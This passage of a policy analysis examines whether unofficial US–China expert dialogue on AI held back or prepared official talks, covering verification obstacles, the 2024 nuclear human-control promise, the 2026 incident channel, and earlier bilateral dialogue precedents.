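But governments also turn down offers of verification. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons, partly because inspectors might learn defence and commercial secrets. China could do the same over AI. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese experts worry that joint tests could be used for spying, and Beijing would probably refuse inspections that gave access to a model's inner workings. The same observers recognise that promises without such access may be hard to verify.

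For the present administration, the lack of verification looks more like an extra argument against limits than the main reason for refusing them. Even if verification were perfect and Trump knew that China had stopped, he would have to give up the chance to extend America's lead, which is what he says he wants. Washington also hasn't offered to make incident reporting binding, although that needs very little verification technology. The lack of verification could be the main obstacle for a later president who wanted a deal and needed 67 senators to believe that China would keep it.

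Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as that will grows. This is sensible, but it means better technology alone won't get the governments to negotiate.

### Signs that binding talks had become available

A government preparing for binding talks has to do things that an exchange of views doesn't require. These would be the most informative:

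- Officials receive a mandate to negotiate. In the United States, they need State Department authorisation under a procedure called Circular 175 before they can negotiate a binding agreement.
- The governments exchange a draft text. The likeliest first one is a protocol for the incident channel.
- Treaty lawyers and AI specialists join the delegations. Chen noted in May that expectations were low partly because neither finance ministry specialises in AI.
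- Either government asks for verification research with a treaty in mind, or the two plan a joint test at one data centre.
- The White House asks Congress to make incident reporting or model testing compulsory, so that it could keep a promise to Beijing.

Agreed definitions would be a weaker sign of willingness, because the two governments would need them for a useful conversation as well as for a treaty. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the first talks to try to settle basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner. Another summit would be an even weaker sign.

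None of the five stronger signs was publicly visible by early December 2026. The lack of news about a mandate or a draft proves little, because governments can keep either secret for months, but a bill in Congress would be much harder to hide.

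## Has unofficial dialogue held back official talks, or anything else?

There is almost no evidence that unofficial dialogue has held back official US–China talks on AI. The evidence that it helped prepare them is a little better, but most of it comes from people who organise, fund or attend the unofficial meetings.

If unofficial dialogue had displaced official talks, officials might have said they saw no need to meet because experts were already talking. Official activity might also have fallen as unofficial activity rose, with nothing else to explain it. If unofficial dialogue had instead prepared the way for official talks, an idea would have appeared there first, reached officials by an identifiable route, and then appeared in what the governments did.

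### Why officials stopped meeting

Experts kept meeting between the Geneva talks of May 2024 and the New York talks of September 2026, but officials did not, so that is the obvious period to check for displacement.

Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author has attended Track II meetings, gives several reasons for the freeze. Many on the American side were dissatisfied with the Geneva talks, and a few months later Washington hosted a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. The Trump administration then showed little interest in AI safety talks, and the two governments argued mostly about chips.

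A Track II participant has an obvious reason to leave Track II off such a list, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. According to AI Safety in China, Xi raised cooperation on AI when he met Trump in October 2025, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI at all. The American side seems to have lacked interest in the subject, regardless of who was handling it.

Kimmel blames political crises for ending many official dialogues with China. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing suspended climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues. Another obstacle, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), is that neither government has institutions that combine the technical capacity to evaluate AI models with authority over national security.

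No official in either country appears to have cited unofficial dialogue as a reason not to meet. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't held back official talks, because an official who was happy to leave the subject to scholars might not admit it. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who once worked on China at the White House, said on the Brookings podcast that he had heard scepticism about Track II both in government and since leaving it. Officials who think little of unofficial meetings are unlikely to rely on them in place of their own or to learn much from them, so Hass's remark is some evidence against both theories.

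Participants in unofficial dialogue kept asking for official talks. In October 2025, during the freeze, former officials and experts from both countries met in Beijing for the eighth round of a Track II dialogue on the digital economy. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), they urged both governments to start bilateral talks on AI safety and security and to formally link unofficial dialogue to official efforts in 2026.

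A critic of unofficial dialogue could cite two passages in the same document. The participants described Track II as "often serving as the only functioning venue" for serious exchange on these issues, and wanted at least as much of it in future. They also proposed a high-level dialogue on loss of control over AI, among leading labs and safety experts, that would not be "subject to bilateral pressures". This forum without governments on one of the gravest AI risks is the nearest thing to displacement in the public record, but it was only proposed, and the same people wanted official talks too.

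### Why the timing proves little

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* notes that unofficial (Track II) dialogues increased after 2023, along with official steps such as the Geneva talks. Official talks then stopped for two years before resuming, while unofficial dialogue continued throughout.

The Brookings–Tsinghua series has kept a pace of about one meeting every six months. Its first nine rounds took 52 months, from October 2019 to February 2024. The next five took at most 28 months, according to the count in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). A series this steady can't easily explain why official talks stopped or why they started again.

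The timing doesn't rule out the possibility that unofficial dialogue made official talks a little less likely in every period. Other series multiplied during the freeze, but the freeze may well have caused that growth. The participants in the digital economy dialogue said that Track II had become more indispensable because official engagement was so poor. If organisers set up meetings when governments stop talking, unofficial dialogue will rise as official dialogue falls, even if it displaces nothing.

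Bad relations also hurt both official and unofficial meetings. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said at Brookings' webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that dialogue gets harder as more sanctions come out. Official and unofficial activity therefore tend to rise and fall together, which would hide a small amount of displacement.

The restart of official talks is also weak evidence that unofficial dialogue prepared the way for them. The unofficial series had been running for six and a half years when Mythos appeared, and official interest revived within weeks. Unofficial work may have affected what officials discussed once they were willing to meet, but it probably didn't make them willing. One freeze and one restart are far too few cases to settle the question.

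### The promise on nuclear weapons

The best-documented claim that unofficial dialogue helped prepare an official commitment concerns the 2024 promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shortly before the Geneva talks, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the American and Chinese teams had already reached a common understanding that humans must control the final decision. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle about six months later, so the organisers did not invent their agreement afterwards to claim credit.

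But officials had the idea too. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. In *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), experts told Breaking Defense before the November 2023 Biden–Xi summit that AI in nuclear command could be a key point of agreement, and China was showing signs of being receptive.

Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. He recalls that Chinese officials were suspicious of American risk-reduction proposals in general, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would separate China's position from Russia's. Scholars could not have decided for the Chinese government whether to accept that difference with Russia.

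People connected with the unofficial talks differ in how much influence they claim for them. Colin Kahl, who led the American team after serving as the Pentagon's policy chief, said in January 2025 that the principle was an area of agreement in the dialogue and that the presidents had since endorsed it. He did not say that one led to the other. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, said the progress came from the two teams' glossary of AI terms. But the glossary can't explain how the promise began, because it came out in August 2024, when by Sullivan's account the governments had been negotiating for at least nine months.

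Official diplomacy may also deserve credit. AI Safety China credits the official talks in Geneva, and Kimmel mentions an official working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. Sullivan also has a reason to credit his colleagues' diplomacy.

The unofficial talks may have somewhat reassured American officials early on that Chinese experts would accept the principle. That would have been useful, but the effect may have been small. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither side made its policy depend on the other's, and that the governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. If they are right, unofficial dialogue could at most have helped produce the announcement.

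### The agenda and the delegations

An anonymous participant in the May 2024 meeting in Thailand told DefenseScoop that without Track II, AI probably wouldn't have been among the seven deliverables of the 2023 summit, because officials had to become comfortable with the subject before recommending it to their leaders. It is plausible that Track II helped in this way, since former officials can brief their old colleagues "over a beer". But AI might have been included anyway, since it was already one of Biden's signature issues and he had signed a sweeping executive order on it about two weeks before the summit.

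The Geneva meeting is evidence against the idea that unofficial dialogue prepares governments for official talks. Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue for years, called the official meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared, with each side expecting a different agenda. By then his group had held nine rounds of talks, partly to help the governments deal with each other directly. Unofficial dialogue can find out what the other side wants to discuss more easily than it can do most other things, but either the experts didn't find out or the officials didn't listen to them.

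There is no public sign that Track II participants joined the 2026 delegations. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) names only Bessent, He Lifeng and Greer, all serving officials, at the September talks in New York. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Beijing would spend the next month deciding which ministry officials to send. Beijing wanted technical talks, which would have given outside experts an opening, but it was apparently choosing among ministries.

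Participants may have briefed the delegations, which would be much harder to see from outside. Chinese officials had at least one chance to hear American ideas, at the Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing less than four weeks before the New York talks. AI cooperation was on the Beijing meeting's agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

There is faint evidence that unofficial dialogue influenced the American agenda for official talks. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent gave his main speech on the AI dialogue to the National Committee on US–China Relations, which co-organised the 2025 digital economy meeting. That meeting had asked for official talks focused on ways of testing and evaluating models, and Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange these. But Singer had publicly recommended the same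 thing in May, and after Mythos it would have been strange to leave testing out. The match shows only that unofficial dialogue can anticipate an official agenda.

### Where did the incident channel come from?

The incident channel looks at first like a success for Track II. On 3 September 2026, three weeks before Trump and Xi agreed to set it up, Xiao suggested that relevant agencies in both countries begin with AI emergency contact points. In May, both she and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had proposed ways to communicate about AI incidents. Geopolitechs reports that American experts also privately called for early-warning systems, incident reporting and cross-border information sharing at unofficial meetings.

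However, Chen reported for Reuters that American officials were also discussing an emergency channel by May, and that they gave Mythos as the reason. The digital economy dialogue's October 2025 agreement was written before Mythos, and its AI recommendations don't include an incident channel. If that group is typical, the idea wasn't yet a priority in unofficial dialogue either, and officials and scholars may have got it from Mythos at about the same time.

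A hotline is an easy idea to come up with. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, had already published a proposal for an "AI hotline" that drew on the 1963 line between Washington and Moscow. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommended a dedicated channel for urgent notifications. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, preferred a standing dialogue based on the two militaries' existing talks about safety at sea. People could have written these policy papers without any Track II meeting.

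The governments have yet to say which incidents count as serious. If they eventually adopt a definition or reporting threshold that a Track II group had already drafted, that would be strong evidence that the group contributed, much better than a match on the general idea.

The table grades each claim by how well its source could know, and by whether something else explains the result.

| Claim | Best source | Main problem | Strength |
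|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agreed on human control of nuclear weapons before the leaders did | Brookings, writing before the event | Comes from an organiser | Good |
| That agreement led to the leaders' promise | Kahl, by implication | Officials had the idea and negotiated for over a year | Weak |
| Track II put AI on the 2023 summit agenda | One anonymous participant | Biden already cared about AI | Weak |
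| Participants joined the 2026 delegations | None | The named negotiators were all officials | No evidence |
| The incident channel came from Track II | Xiao's articles | Officials were discussing one by May | Weak |

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that joint statements from unofficial dialogues "have informed" later official negotiations. The ITU is not one of the organisers and has no obvious stake in US–China dialogues, but "informed" could mean that negotiators borrowed a clause or only that someone had read about the statements.

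### Could it displace anything else?

Even if binding talks are out of reach, unofficial dialogue might displace something more modest, most likely official talks that don't aim at a treaty. The potential harm is much greater than with binding talks, because governments do hold talks of this kind. Unofficial dialogue is also a closer substitute for them, since scholars can exchange views even though they can't sign a treaty. A government that only wants to know how the other side thinks about AI could learn much of that from a well-connected professor.

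Edelman, the former US official in the Brookings talks, says on the podcast that officials lack the time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies, and rely on outsiders to explore ideas. In his account, experts do work that officials wouldn't otherwise do. Sullivan, whose administration held the Geneva talks, calls Track II valuable but sees "no substitute" for direct engagement between governments. Neither man describes a government forgoing official talks because unofficial ones were taking place. Still, if unofficial dialogue displaces anything, it is more likely to be an early, exploratory official meeting than a treaty negotiation.

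Unofficial dialogue is less likely to have held back domestic law. Legislators might feel less pressure to regulate AI companies if they believed that experts were settling matters with China, but few voters know that these meetings exist, and the Brookings–Tsinghua group published nothing about its talks for the first few years. California passed a frontier AI safety law in 2025, while unofficial dialogue was flourishing.

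The effect on domestic law could even be positive. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts tell the Americans that a country so worried about frontier AI should regulate its own companies first. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the Brookings series, says that if each country thinks the other doesn't understand how AI can fail, both have an excuse to cut corners. In the early rounds, the two teams wrote memos for each other on how AI systems fail, which he says helped them argue against rushing military AI into use. He is praising his own project and doesn't name a decision that it changed. But "China will race ahead regardless" is a common American argument against safety rules, and evidence of Chinese caution would weaken it.

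Unofficial dialogue takes up experts' time. Xiao Qian describes a pool of nearly 30 experts in China, and apparently more than 20 on the American side, who contribute to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in some way. If 50 people each spent three weeks a year on it, that would equal about three full-time jobs. A dozen dialogues of that size would equal fewer than 40, which is few for two large governments but perhaps not for the small group of people who understand both AI and the other country.

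Whether unofficial dialogue holds anything back depends on what its participants would otherwise do. China-US Focus found that most participants come from foreign policy or the military, whereas both governments are short of people who can evaluate AI models. Many of the Americans are also former officials. Someone who left the government with Biden is unlikely to get a job negotiating for Trump, so a week spent at a Track II meeting probably takes nothing away from official talks. More is lost when working AI researchers attend, because they might otherwise test models or develop ways to verify an agreement. The philanthropic foundations that pay for the Brookings series could pay for verification research instead, though a funder interested in peace between great powers might not choose to.

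### Is official dialogue the more likely substitute?

A critic who wants a treaty probably has more reason to worry about the 2026 AI dialogue than about any meeting of scholars. A president can announce an official dialogue. Leaders can't get much credit for unofficial (Track II) meetings, because the deniability that makes them safe for governments also leaves leaders with almost nothing to announce.

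According to Kimmel, governments may want to talk but do nothing because they need something to announce from a summit that otherwise went badly, or because they want to look like a responsible power. In September 2026, Trump agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The agreement let him respond to fears of a catastrophe without restricting any company.

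Unlike unofficial dialogue, official dialogue also takes up the time of officials who would be needed to negotiate a treaty. A treaty would need some attention from Bessent and He Lifeng, or at least from their senior staff. The two have a limited number of days together, and using them to compare testing methods leaves less time to bargain over limits.

Some supporters of the dialogue want to keep it separate from any treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander think any international regulatory cooperation should proceed separately, and that a wider forum growing out of the talks should stay "rigidly non-regulatory". Their reasons are sensible, since officials may speak more freely about risks if nothing they say can become a concession. But if both governments follow this advice and never open the separate negotiation, the dialogue will be their entire policy.

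This argument is still hypothetical. If the US government used the dialogue as a substitute, it might tell Congress that a bill on AI talks was unnecessary because the dialogue already existed, or turn down a Chinese proposal for the same reason. Neither seems to have happened by early December 2026. The 17 senators asked for a formal agreement four months after the governments announced the talks, so the announcement evidently hadn't satisfied them.

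Binding talks are unlikely, which also limits this harm. Trump rejected limits on AI before any dialogue with China on the subject began, and he probably would have kept rejecting them without it. Official dialogue is a stronger substitute for binding talks than unofficial dialogue is, but it has just as little to displace.

### How negotiations usually begin

Defenders of the 2026 AI dialogue reply that governments nearly always talk before they negotiate. Sullivan points out that the rules of nuclear arms control took years to devise. Kimmel expects information exchanges to prepare the way for more ambitious arrangements. Even MacCarthy and Schonander concede that red lines might enter the talks once the two sides trust each other a little more.

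Most treaties began with officials exchanging views, but that doesn't show that most such exchanges lead to treaties, which is the claim that matters here. Two earlier US–China dialogues turned out very differently.

Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two militaries signed in 1998 to set up regular talks about safety at sea and in the air. They take it as proof that Washington and Beijing can keep a narrow dialogue going, and its survival through several crises supports them. But it didn't prevent the collision of an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001, and the two defence ministries didn't sign memoranda on how their ships and aircraft should behave until 2014. The ministries have gone little further since.

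Climate talks went faster. The two governments set up a working group in 2013, announced their emissions targets together in November 2014, and joined the Paris Agreement within the next two years. This success was limited, because the treaty doesn't bind either country to meet its target.

The climate negotiators also had a deadline. In 2011 almost every government agreed to adopt a new climate agreement with legal force by 2015, so American and Chinese officials knew what their conversations were for. The 2026 AI dialogue has no deadline, and neither government has said it should end in an agreement.
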